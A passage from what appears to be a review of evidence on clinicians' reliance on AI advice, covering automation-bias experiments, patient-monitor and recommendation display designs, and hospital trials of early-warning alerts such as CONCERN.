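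A doctor can also stop a recommendation and still be influenced by it. After seeing the screen, doctors changed at least one of their doses in 46% of cases. They changed noradrenaline doses by an average of 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice. The unsafe doses were much further from normal practice, so going even a small part of the way towards them was a large change. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for help.

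In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then followed a script and tried up to three times to persuade the doctor to accept the AI's advice. Two of the 38 doctors, both juniors, gave way and accepted a dose they had just stopped. That is 5%, but with so few doctors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 18%. On a real ward, remarks against the AI's advice are often more valuable, like the daughter's comment that Mr Lund wasn't himself. The study did not test whether doctors would listen to such remarks.

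### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which worked properly for only 19 of them. Six of the 19 were seniors, so the results mostly describe juniors. The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen 37% more often in unsafe cases than in safe ones, an average of 960 times against 700. They did not look at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin any more often after unsafe advice.

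Festor and colleagues interpret this as the doctors making no visible effort to find out why the advice might be wrong. But the doctors may not have needed to. They had examined the patient a few minutes earlier and chosen their own doses, so they could compare the recommendation with what they already knew. That works well when the doctor's knowledge is recent, but it would work badly for Mr Lund's day nurse, whose readings were two hours old at 16:00, because the useful response there was to measure again.

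In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the same kind of data to learn about explanations. The screen showed four explanations next to each recommendation: how much better the recommended action was than the alternatives, the predicted change in the patient's risk of death, the five pieces of patient data that mattered most, and the three past cases that had most influenced the system. The hope is that doctors will read such explanations, spot the flaw in a bad recommendation and reject the advice.

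The eye-tracking data gave little support to that hope. Doctors' eyes settled on an explanation 94 times on average in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, but the study was too small to tell whether the difference was real. Nearly all the extra attention in unsafe cases went to the recommendation itself. Afterwards, the doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but the explanations they rated highly were not the ones they had looked at most. A hospital that surveys its staff about a new display may therefore learn little about whether they use it.

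This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem, because each patient's explanations were identical whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe. Even a doctor who studied them closely would have found nothing written to explain the dangerous dose. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that testing good and bad explanations separately would have needed more groups of doctors. They also cite an experiment with people outside medicine in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, whether or not the explanation was good.

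Most of the study's other limits probably made the doctors look safer than they would be at work. They had no time pressure and no other patients to look after. They knew that the tool had done well on past records but had not been tested prospectively on new patients, which gave them a reason to be careful. After every case, the researchers asked them whether they would stop the machine, a prompt they would not get on a real ward. The errors were also extreme, and Festor and colleagues accept that this may have inflated the stopping rate. One limit works the other way, since doctors may take more care with a living patient than with a mannequin. On balance, the 17% of unsafe doses that got through is better treated as a minimum than as an estimate for practice.

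### Clinicians who followed wrong advice

Earlier experiments were less reassuring. In a randomized study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues had clinicians diagnose patients from written cases, some with help from a systematically biased AI model. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that the biased advice made the clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. In 2021, Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice written by people and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice harmed accuracy whichever label it had. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a confident second opinion.

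The mammography study, by Dratsch and colleagues, found the largest drop in correct ratings. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers gave the correct rating only 19.8% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, down from 79.7%. Moderately experienced readers did little better, dropping from 81.3% to 24.8%. The most experienced group started at 82.3% and still fell to 45.5%.

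Since 2025 researchers have run similar tests with language models, which can give fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomized trial of doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases.

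Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning. Doctors given clean advice averaged 84.9% and those given flawed advice 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If these averages cover all six cases, and the flawed advice did no harm on the three cases without errors, the loss on the other three was about twice as large. Doctors were free to ignore the tool, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

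The trial had no group without the course, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not make the doctors immune to wrong AI advice. The trial also had no group without AI, so it didn't test whether doctors with a sometimes-wrong assistant do worse than doctors with none. Other work suggests that they can when the advice is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals who were significantly less accurate with incorrect AI advice than they were unaided.

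In the experiment closest to Mr Lund's ward, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to monitor patients remotely and rate, from 0 to 10, how worried they were that each patient was heading for an emergency. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate AI predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%. When the predictions were most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%. Good performance meant more concern for emergency patients and less for the others, so a fall of that size presumably means that participants worried more about stable patients than about those in danger.

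All participants could see the vital signs and laboratory results, and some also saw notes that the software had attached to relevant data. These notes could contradict a wrong prediction, but they made little difference. Participants followed the prediction, which the software displayed as a solid red bar.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a similar danger in a tool that helped doctors overall. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers questions with citations. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones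 to wrong ones.

In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) when they judged that none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they judged that at least one did.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so a wrong answer that was already persuasive could have led a doctor both to see support in the source and to change her mind. Still, citations are supposed to let doctors check an answer, and these doctors, who had read and rated the sources, were protected only when the source clearly did not match the answer.

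Researchers have begun to test remedies. Some of the Pakistani trial's researchers ran another, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, in which 72 doctors trained in AI used ChatGPT-5.1. The model's advice again contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light is a second check by software, so it will help least when all the models make the same mistake.

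Another remedy is for the software to withhold some predictions and leave those cases to the clinician. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a randomized study with clinicians, found less harm overall, but clinicians missed more real cases (false negatives). They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the patient was fine.

### Why the results differ

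The simplest explanation for the London result is that the errors were obvious. An intensive-care doctor knows the usual range for noradrenaline and can see at a glance that a dose is far outside it. A diagnosis has no such range, so the doctor has to work through the case again to check it. This explanation fits the review of medical education, which reports that clinicians defer to software more as its output gets harder to verify.

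Large errors aren't always obvious, though. In the Ohio State experiment, the most inaccurate predictions did the most damage. A student with little experience of deteriorating patients may have no firm expectation to compare a prediction with, so a wildly wrong 90% looks much like a correct one. The London doctors were probably protected because the error was extreme and they also had a dose of their own to compare it with.

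Evidence that expertise helps is mixed. In the mammography study, more experienced radiologists were misled less, but even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In the London study, experience made little measurable difference to whether doctors stopped unsafe advice. Experienced doctors may also be less likely to ask for help when they are misled, since the senior doctors in London asked much less often in general.

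When doctors see the AI's advice also matters, because a doctor who has already committed to an answer has a reason to defend it. The London doctors had to name their doses before seeing the AI's, while doctors in the Pakistani trial could consult ChatGPT whenever they liked. But the dermatologists also answered first, and when CORA was wrong they still abandoned 17 of their 48 correct answers, so committing first is at best a partial safeguard. A 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues compared workflows in which the AI gave the first opinion or the second. *AI Consilium* reports that both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, and that neither automatically did better than the AI alone.

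A language model asked for a second opinion may simply agree with the clinician. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested this in simulations on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. When the models were given a clinician's reasoning first, the share of runs in which at least three of their possible diagnoses matched the clinician's rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. Expert reasoning made the models more accurate, partly because they repeated it, while deliberately misleading reasoning made 14 of 21 model versions significantly worse. A doctor who types her own theory into the prompt and gets it back may feel more certain without having learned anything. For the second opinion to be worth having, she should form her view before reading the model's and leave it out of the prompt.

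These results don't fit the common explanation that clinicians miss unsafe advice because they lack time. The Pakistani doctors had 75 minutes for six cases, or 12.5 minutes each. The London doctors with eye-tracking data took 5.4 minutes per case on average and did better. The tasks were too different for this to prove that time is unimportant, and a nurse with three other patients waiting surely checks less. But none of these experiments varied only the time available.

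Clinicians' expectations of a tool probably matter more than most of the studies allow for. The London doctors knew that their tool was unproven, whereas the radiologists had watched theirs be right ten times in a row. Errors were also far more common in all of these experiments than a hospital would tolerate, with a third of the recommendations wrong in London and half in the flawed group in Pakistan. A clinician who sees a bad recommendation every few cases has reason to stay alert, but one who sees them months apart may not. A session of an hour or so can't reproduce months of correct recommendations.

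### Whether reliance is the right thing to measure

All these experiments test, in some form, whether clinicians accepted the advice. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that this is often the wrong question. Experimenters usually assume that the software and the clinician are doing the same task, and that the clinician then accepts or rejects the software's answer. In practice, a clinician may follow only part of a recommendation, or see it at a different point in her work than the experiment assumed, such as after placing the order. The prediction may cover only a small part of what she is trying to do, and she may find the software useful for something else, such as explaining a decision to a patient.

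Their most pointed example is a clinician who accepts an incorrect diagnosis from the AI. An experiment would count her as misled, but the diagnosis might also prompt her to order a test or see the patient again soon, and the patient could end up better off.

The London study partly supports this. If Festor and colleagues had recorded only whether doctors accepted or rejected the AI's advice, they would have missed the doctors who did not stop a dangerous dose but asked a senior about it, which could protect the patient. They would also have missed any who moved their own dose towards the AI's before saying they would stop it, which could harm the patient.

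*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologists' final diagnosis matched the wrong output in 93 of those cases (78%). That figure overstates automation bias, because in 81 of the 93 cases the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only 12 diagnoses had changed from right to wrong, while 477 had changed from wrong to right.

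How often clinicians agree with a wrong AI is therefore a poor measure of harm. The same numbers can still be worrying if we count only the cases where the clinician had been right beforehand. Since 81 of the 120 diagnoses were wrong anyway, at most 39 had been right, and the pathologists abandoned 12 of those. That is at least 31%, close to the 35% of right answers that the dermatologists abandoned when CORA was wrong. Harm was rare in the pathology trial mainly because the AI was rarely wrong, and the pathologists' checking did less to prevent it than the total suggests.

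The argument doesn't justify a hospital's decision to stop measuring reliance, and Sivaraman and colleagues don't recommend that. They want researchers to study reliance within realistic work and to consider what the clinician was ultimately trying to achieve. How much their objection matters depends on the clinician's task. A clinician can respond to a diagnostic suggestion in many ways besides accepting or rejecting it. But when a pump is about to give a dose, the nurse either stops it in time or doesn't, so a simple measure of whether she stopped it is the right one.

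More realistic studies have begun to appear, but they have trouble testing how clinicians respond to errors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies have used written cases, and instead tests spoken AI suggestions during a simulated consultation. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients. To check whether specialists had copied the chatbot's assessments, the researchers tried to tell from the notes alone which doctors had used it, and did little better than chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying in those clinics, but it can't show whether the specialists would have caught a dangerous error, because planting one in a real patient's care would be unethical.

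Reliance is also a poor measure of situational awareness. One doctor may stop a vasopressor dose because the number looks odd, and another because she has worked out its effect on a patient with leaking heart valves. The London study would score them the same, but they would probably respond differently to a dose that was only moderately wrong, or an hour later when the patient had changed. An experimenter could distinguish them with Endsley's method, by pausing the simulation just before the recommendation appears and asking each doctor about the patient's condition.

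## Experiments on displays and on how AI advice is presented

Researchers who design patient monitors have long tested them by showing clinicians a screen briefly, taking it away and asking what the patient's vital signs were. This tests whether a display helps clinicians perceive information. Fewer experiments test whether it helps them understand what the information means or predict what will happen next. Experiments on AI displays usually measure decisions and opinions instead.

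### Taking in a patient at a glance

A standard monitor shows a separate number and curve for each sensor, and clinicians have to combine them in little time. According to *The Visual Patient Avatar ICU Facilitates Information Transfer of Written Information*, intensive-care staff spend about 3% of their working time looking at the monitor, or just under 15 minutes in an eight-hour day. The numbers also look alike, since a pulse and an oxygen saturation can both be anywhere between 60 and 100, and this makes an unexpected change easier to miss.

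The Visual Patient, which David Tscholl and colleagues in Zurich introduced in 2018, replaces the numbers on a patient monitor with an animated figure of the patient. The figure breathes and pulsates, and it changes colour when oxygen saturation falls. *Comparing Classroom Instruction to Individual Instruction* summarizes the original finding that, after a brief look, anaesthesia staff recalled more vital signs from the avatar than from a conventional monitor, felt more confident and found that the task took less effort. Bergauer, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Avatar-based patient monitoring improves information transfer, diagnostic confidence and reduces perceived workload*, found the same advantages in a computer-based test with intensive-care staff at several hospitals.

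Recalling vital signs requires only perception. A more realistic simulation at the University Hospital of Zurich, in which 104 doctors and nurses worked in 52 teams on anaesthesia emergencies, came closer to testing understanding. *User Perceptions of Different Vital Signs Monitor Modalities During High-Fidelity Simulation* reports that teams were more likely to name the correct cause of the emergency when they had the avatar. With a split screen that showed the avatar beside the usual numbers, they handled the emergency no worse than with the usual monitor. That result rules out a substantial decline in performance, but it doesn't show that patients would be treated better. The avatar's inventors took part in much of this research, so tests by other groups would be useful.

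Other designers have combined measurements into a picture that nurses can read from across the room. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes an experiment in which 16 intensive-care nurses each looked after two patients and had to decide which one needed attention first. One of the new displays looked like a clock face and showed 12 hours of readings, with new values replacing the oldest. Nurses decided faster and more accurately with the new displays than with a commercial monitor and infusion pumps, and they reported less frustration. Nine of the 16 still preferred the conventional equipment, and nobody asked them why. If a hospital lets its staff vote on a display, they may therefore choose the one they work less well with, although familiarity could change both their preference and their performance.

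Ecological interface design aims to help operators understand the system they control. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed it around 1990 from research on the reliability of people who run complex plants. The designer starts with the system rather than the user's habits, and describes it at five levels, from its purpose and the laws it obeys down to the position of its parts. The display then shows the system's constraints, so that an operator can see when something breaks one, even if no designer foresaw the fault. For an automated insulin pump, a screen could plot the glucose level against the insulin needed to maintain it, and shade the patient's normal region. An infection would move the point out of that region while the glucose level alone still looked normal. Engineers have drawings of a plant's pipes and valves, but no such drawings exist for a patient, so a medical version has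 to rely on rougher constraints.

### A summary or a recommendation for an injured child

These displays leave the decision to the clinician. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when software adds a recommendation and the clinician has almost no time to think about it. The setting was the emergency treatment of injured children, in which a team leader has to decide within minutes whether a child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

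They first surveyed 19 doctors about what such software should show. Seventeen wanted a recommendation, and 15 wanted the probability that the child would need the treatment. Only three wanted to know how well the model performed, although doctors need this to judge how far to trust the recommendation and the probability. In interviews, nine doctors asked for a clean screen that highlighted abnormal findings and changes over time. One complained that "medium risk" would not make clear whether the software recommended the treatment.

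Thirty-five surgeons, other doctors and advanced practice providers from six health systems took part in the experiment online. Each worked through 12 cases based on real children, which the researchers chose because the decision was borderline. A recorded voice read out the ambulance report and the examination findings in about 90 seconds, and participants had to answer no later than 30 seconds after it finished. In three cases they had no AI. In another three, a display filled in the findings as the voice reported them and marked the abnormal ones (the synthesis). In the other six, the same display added a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment once the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

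The researchers analysed 816 decisions after excluding one participant who had technical trouble. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the synthesis and recommendation as with no AI (plausible range 1.2 to 2.7). With the synthesis alone, they were 1.26 times as high (0.8 to 2.0), but this increase could be due to chance. The difference between the two displays could also be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that adding a recommendation to the synthesis improves decisions. Neither display slowed participants down.

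The results look stranger when divided by the moment at which participants settled on their final answer:

| Support | Correct, if settled during the report | Correct, if settled after it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% |
| Synthesis | 55% | 65% |
| Synthesis and recommendation | 64% | 68% |

The two AI displays were identical until the voice stopped, but participants who would later get a recommendation were already doing better (64% against 55%). Part of this difference is an artefact, because anyone who corrected a wrong answer after seeing the recommendation moved from the first column to the second. But there were few such corrections, and moving them back to the first column lowers the 64% only to about 61%.

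The recommendation had little opportunity to help. In a third of the decisions, participants had moved on to the next case before it appeared. When participants had already chosen a wrong answer and then saw a correct recommendation, they corrected their answer 15 times and kept it 51 times. Those 15 corrections, out of 408 decisions, account for less than 4 percentage points of accuracy, but accuracy with this display was roughly 9 points higher than with no AI. The rest of the difference may be chance, or people may think harder when they expect a recommendation from an AI. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that the recommendations worked mainly by prompting participants to check their own decisions, which would also explain why accuracy did not clearly differ between cases with right and wrong recommendations.

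Eighteen participants said they had considered the AI's recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. An emergency doctor welcomed disagreement, even from an AI that was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think", but a surgeon found it "discomfiting". A surgical trainee expected to be more afraid to go against the AI in a real emergency, and others worried that ignoring a recommendation could cause distrust in the team or count against them in court.

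Participants worried much less about the synthesis, which one trainee called "pretty objective". That seems too generous, because somebody chooses what goes into a summary, and that choice directs attention. This one showed the findings the team had collected but didn't list those it still lacked. Participants gave about half of their first answers before hearing any examination findings. A line reading "abdomen not yet examined" might have made some of them wait, and Mastrianni and colleagues recommend testing something similar.

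### Risk over time, with the data underneath

Many care pathways last for months. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, a system for these longer pathways, in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*. AICare draws a patient's estimated risk as a curve across all their visits. The clinician can point at any visit to see the readings behind the estimate, or pick a laboratory value from a ranked list and lay its history over the curve. A language model adds a short written summary, and another view compares the patient with others.

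Sixteen clinicians, ranging from medical students to chief physicians, took part. They came from three hospital departments in China, with 13 in nephrology (kidney medicine) and three in obstetrics. Each judged ten past cases, five with AICare and five from a plain summary of the same records. The nephrology staff estimated whether a patient with kidney failure would die within a year, and the obstetricians estimated whether a woman carrying more than one baby would give birth early.

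Participants rated their mental workload at 41.6 out of 100 with AICare and 47.5 without it. Their confidence in their answers was also higher with AICare, at 3.7 out of 5 compared with 3.3, and they took about two minutes per case either way. The researchers compared accuracy only for the eight participants at one hospital, who each answered five cases with AICare and five without. Accuracy in this group rose from 62.5% (25 of 40 correct) to 72.5% (29 of 40) with AICare, a difference that could easily be chance. The group's three junior clinicians got 9 of 15 cases right with AICare, down from 11 without it.

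AICare increased people's confidence without good evidence that it improved their accuracy. This matters for escalation because a confident clinician has less reason to ask a colleague. A larger study may show a better result, but this one is a reason to measure accuracy and confidence together.

Some participants found it useful to be able to question the data. One doctor, who usually watched albumin and potassium, saw that the model gave weight to sodium and a hormone level, and said this had opened up her thinking. Another lost trust when the written summary mentioned digestive disease in a patient whose record had a zero for it. She was able to catch the error because the record was on the same screen. In recordings of 12 participants, senior clinicians inspected points on the curve 2.1 times on average and juniors 0.6 times. Zhu and colleagues conclude that seniors tested the model while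 juniors used it to organize their analysis. This is tentative because the recordings included only three juniors. If it holds, juniors use the checking tools less than seniors do, although they are more likely to need them.

Several participants also called the curve messy or overwhelming once they had laid a few laboratory values over it. An obstetrician distrusted how the system fills in missing measurements, for example by carrying the last value forward or using a typical one. Her doubt seems justified, because a curve drawn from carried-forward values on Mr Lund's afternoon would have been reassuringly flat.

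### A concern signal that builds up

A risk curve can also fluctuate erratically. In *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents*, Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues (2026) propose a signal that accumulates over several hours, as a nurse's worry does, so that staff can see how long concern has been rising. They tested it without clinicians, on synthetic ward patients whose hourly readings a language model had generated. A second language model wrote notes to accompany the software's decisions but did not influence them.

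The software first turns each hour's readings into three numbers between 0 and 1:

- Stability, *S*, starts at 1. It loses 0.3 if mean arterial pressure is below 75, 0.3 if oxygen saturation is below 94%, 0.2 if the breathing rate is above 22 and 0.2 if the temperature is 38.3 °C or more.
- Urgency, *U*, starts at 0 and gains 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the same four problems.
- Control margin, *C*, stands for the patient's remaining reserve. It starts at 1 and loses 0.4 for an abnormal mental state and 0.4 for reduced urine.

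It then combines them into an "escalation pressure":

*E* = 0.4(1 − *S*) + 0.4*U* + 0.2(1 − *C*)

At 0.4 the software advises closer watching, and at 0.6 it escalates.

The researchers compared three versions that differ in memory. Call the three numbers for the current hour *r*ₜ, and the stored numbers from which the software calculates the pressure *z*ₜ. The version with no memory uses the current hour alone, so *z*ₜ = *r*ₜ. The smoothed version mixes in the past:

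*z*ₜ = 0.3*r*ₜ + 0.7*z*ₜ₋₁

The third version adds momentum, so that a change in one direction tends to continue. It calculates a mixture *m*, then a speed *v*, and adds them:

*m*ₜ = α*r*ₜ + (1 − α)*z*ₜ₋₁

*v*ₜ = 0.6(*m*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁) + 0.4*v*ₜ₋₁

*z*ₜ = *m*ₜ + *v*ₜ, kept between 0 and 1

The value of α is 0.4 if any of the three numbers has fallen below its stored value and 0.15 otherwise, so that the signal responds faster to declines than to improvements.

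An invented patient is well in hour 1. In hours 2 and 3 he has low blood pressure, fast breathing, a fever and new confusion, which gives *S* = 0.3, *U* = 0.7 and *C* = 0.6. The momentary pressure is 0.28 + 0.28 + 0.08 = 0.64. In hour 4 all his readings are normal again. Because the three numbers move in proportion, we can smooth the pressure directly. With momentum, hour 2 gives *m* = 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.26 and *v* = 0.6 × 0.26 = 0.15, which add up to 0.41.

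| Hour | No memory | Smoothed | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The version with no memory escalates in hour 2 and the one with momentum in hour 3. The smoothed version doesn't escalate at all. If the patient had stayed as ill as he was in hour 3, it would have escalated in hour 9, seven hours after the version with no memory. Smoothing the line delays escalation, and seven hours is far too long for a patient with low blood pressure and new confusion.

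The results at hour 4 show a flaw in the published formula. The pressure with momentum drops from 0.62 to 0.27 in one hour, although the design should make concern fade slowly. When a patient improves, urgency falls below its stored value, so the formula uses the fast α that was meant for when a patient gets worse. The slow α would have given a pressure of 0.52. Unless the researchers' program differs from their formula, a brief improvement can erase most of the accumulated concern.

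In the simulations, memory made the signal smoother but did not give more warning. The largest hourly jump averaged 0.38 without memory, 0.22 with momentum and 0.13 with smoothing. The average time between the pressure first passing 0.3 and the software escalating was 2.5 hours without memory, 2.3 with momentum and 2.0 with smoothing.

The yes-or-no limits are another weakness. At 18:00 Mr Lund had a breathing rate of 21 and a temperature of 38.2 °C, each just inside its limit. If his mean arterial pressure was still above 75, his escalation pressure would have been zero, while his NEWS total was 4. The first step discards changes within the limits, so the memory added later can't detect a slow drift there. Showing how long concern has been rising still seems a good idea, and the night nurse could have used it at the handover, but it needs finer inputs and a test with nurses.

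### Choosing between designs

None of these experiments compared a trend with a single score. A nurse who used AICare said that the trend was "far more valuable", but the alternative she had tried was a summary without AI. The case for showing trends, as on Mr Lund's ward, rests mostly on reasoning. *A Novel Continuous Real-Time Vital Signs Viewer for Intensive Care Units* points out that traditional bedside monitors show only current values. The complaints about AICare suggest showing one or two trend lines and keeping the rest a click away.

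The choice between a synthesis and a recommendation probably depends on which failure a hospital is more worried about. The trauma experiment somewhat supports recommendations when a decision can't wait. The lumberjack effect counts against them if the software may fail. On a ward like Mr Lund's, where the nurse has hours to decide, a synthesis seems the safer default.

Several experiments have examined whether people should see the AI's advice before or after forming their own view. Mastrianni and colleagues summarize three that put people under time pressure, though none tested experts in the task. In one, participants saw the AI's prediction first, and those with less time were less able to move away from a wrong one. In another, participants decided first, and those with less time were less willing to give up their own answer. Hurried people seem to stick with whichever answer came first.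 The third experiment found that showing the advice first saved time with about the same accuracy. Asking people to commit before they see the advice makes them accept less of it, whether it is right or wrong, and they tend to find such systems less useful. Despite these drawbacks, asking doctors to decide first is worthwhile when they have a few minutes to consider a drug dose, but perhaps not when they are treating a bleeding child.

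In an emergency, an early recommendation from the software can still influence the team, but it is based on half the findings. A later one is better informed, but many people have made up their minds by the time it arrives. This happened with a third of the decisions in the trauma experiment.

There is less evidence about showing uncertainty. The closest thing to a test is the traffic light that helped AI-trained doctors in Pakistan, but it was shown together with general accuracy figures. The doctor who objected to "medium risk" suggested that a vague label can make matters worse. Missing data is simpler to show. A screen that showed "6%, based on readings from 14:00" would have prompted Mr Lund's day nurse to measure again. No experiment here tested such a line, but it would take almost no effort to add and is hard to misread.

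### How far these tests are from a ward

All this evidence is open to objection because it comes from people who were not looking after patients at the time. In *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, Wilson, Natali and colleagues (2025) sorted 405 papers on software for clinical decisions, separating "bench" studies, which test software under idealized conditions, from "situated" ones, which test clinicians and software together in something like their working conditions. Any concession to real work could qualify a study as situated, yet they still found comparatively few situated studies that collected new evidence as the work happened.

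AICare's researchers describe their experiment as a real-world study. The hospitals do have the system installed, but participants judged old cases in a quiet office with a researcher beside them. Some hospitals run new software in "shadow mode", in which it makes suggestions about current patients but nobody sees the suggestions. Wilson and colleagues value the data this produces, but it can't test a display because no clinician uses one.

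Some displays are now used in patient care, including a commercial version of the Visual Patient. Researchers have interviewed anaesthesia staff who use it, for example in *Pediatric Anesthesia Providers' Perspective on the Real-Life Implementation*. Interviews can show why staff stop looking at a display, but not whether it makes patients safer.

A display can also depend on conditions found only in some parts of a hospital. The avatar comes from operating theatres and intensive care, where sensors measure vital signs continuously. *Using a Wearable-Based Animated Patient Avatar to Improve Patients’ Perception* notes that staff on general wards usually check them only at intervals. Without continuous sensors, Mr Lund's avatar would have kept showing calm breathing at 18 breaths a minute from two o'clock until six.

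## Trials of AI alerts in hospitals and clinics

Trials in working hospitals, unlike simulations, can show whether fewer patients die once staff have the software, but their results conflict. After some hospitals introduced alerts, deaths among high-risk patients fell by about a sixth. At another, the alerts identified the right patients, but those patients were no less likely to die or to need intensive care. The results may differ partly because alerts help with only one of the two parts of a rapid response system. A review by AHRQ, the American government's agency for healthcare quality, describes these parts as recognizing that a patient is deteriorating, which includes calling for help, and responding. The response depends on who receives the alert and what the hospital expects them to do.

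### A score built from nurses' attention

The best evidence that an early warning system can save lives comes from CONCERN, which analyses how nurses use patient records. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check on him more often, take observations early and add comments. Pallor or a slight change in mental state may prompt this, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. CONCERN's model calculates a risk score every hour from the timing and frequency of these assessments, so the score can rise before the patient's readings worsen.

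CONCERN's designers started from the observation that colleagues rarely read what nurses write about their concerns. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* points out that nurses could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front of a paper chart, but that electronic records have nothing that stands out in the same way. CONCERN shows its score to both doctors and nurses and leaves them to decide what to do.

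Mr Lund's day nurse recorded nothing at 16:00, so CONCERN would have had no new entry to use. If she had taken an extra set of observations, their early timing could have raised his score even if every reading was normal. The score therefore depends on nurses continuing to have hunches and act on them. If they came to rely on the score and checked patients only when it rose, they would stop recording the information used to calculate it.

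In the trial, published in 2025, Sarah Rossetti and colleagues randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems to use CONCERN or continue as usual, and compared about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or one death avoided for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Clinician. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6% lower, stays were 11.2% shorter and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower, according to *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* in Becker's Hospital Review.

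The researchers randomized units because nurses on the same ward can't use a score for one patient and forget about it for the next. With only 74 units, a few with unusually sick patients can end up in one group by chance and affect a result based on rare deaths. The trial also counted deaths in hospital, and patients who go home sooner have less time to die there, so a count of deaths within 30 days would be more convincing. A fall of about a third is surprisingly large for a score that left the response to staff, and another trial should test it before hospitals rely on an effect of that size.

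In CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*, a member of the trial's research team says that 12% more people left the hospital alive. This figure is misleading and can't be literally true, because about 99% of patients on the comparison units already left alive. He presumably means that patients went home alive at a faster rate, which would fit the shorter stays.

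Patients on CONCERN units were also 24.9% more likely at any given moment to have an unanticipated transfer to intensive care. The same article interprets this as staff escalating in time, which may well be right, because deaths fell. But the researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the result. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed such transfers among the negative outcomes the system was supposed to reduce. The extra transfers may also strain a hospital with few free intensive-care beds. Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial favorably for other doctors, advises hospitals to add intensive-care capacity before adopting the system.

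### Texting the rapid response team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, made its alerts harder to ignore by sending them to the rapid response team's mobile phones. The alerts use the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 built into Epic's patient record software. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes from 31 items in the patient's record (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). Scores below 30 are green and scores from 30 to 59 are yellow. When a score reaches 60, it turns red and the team receives a message.

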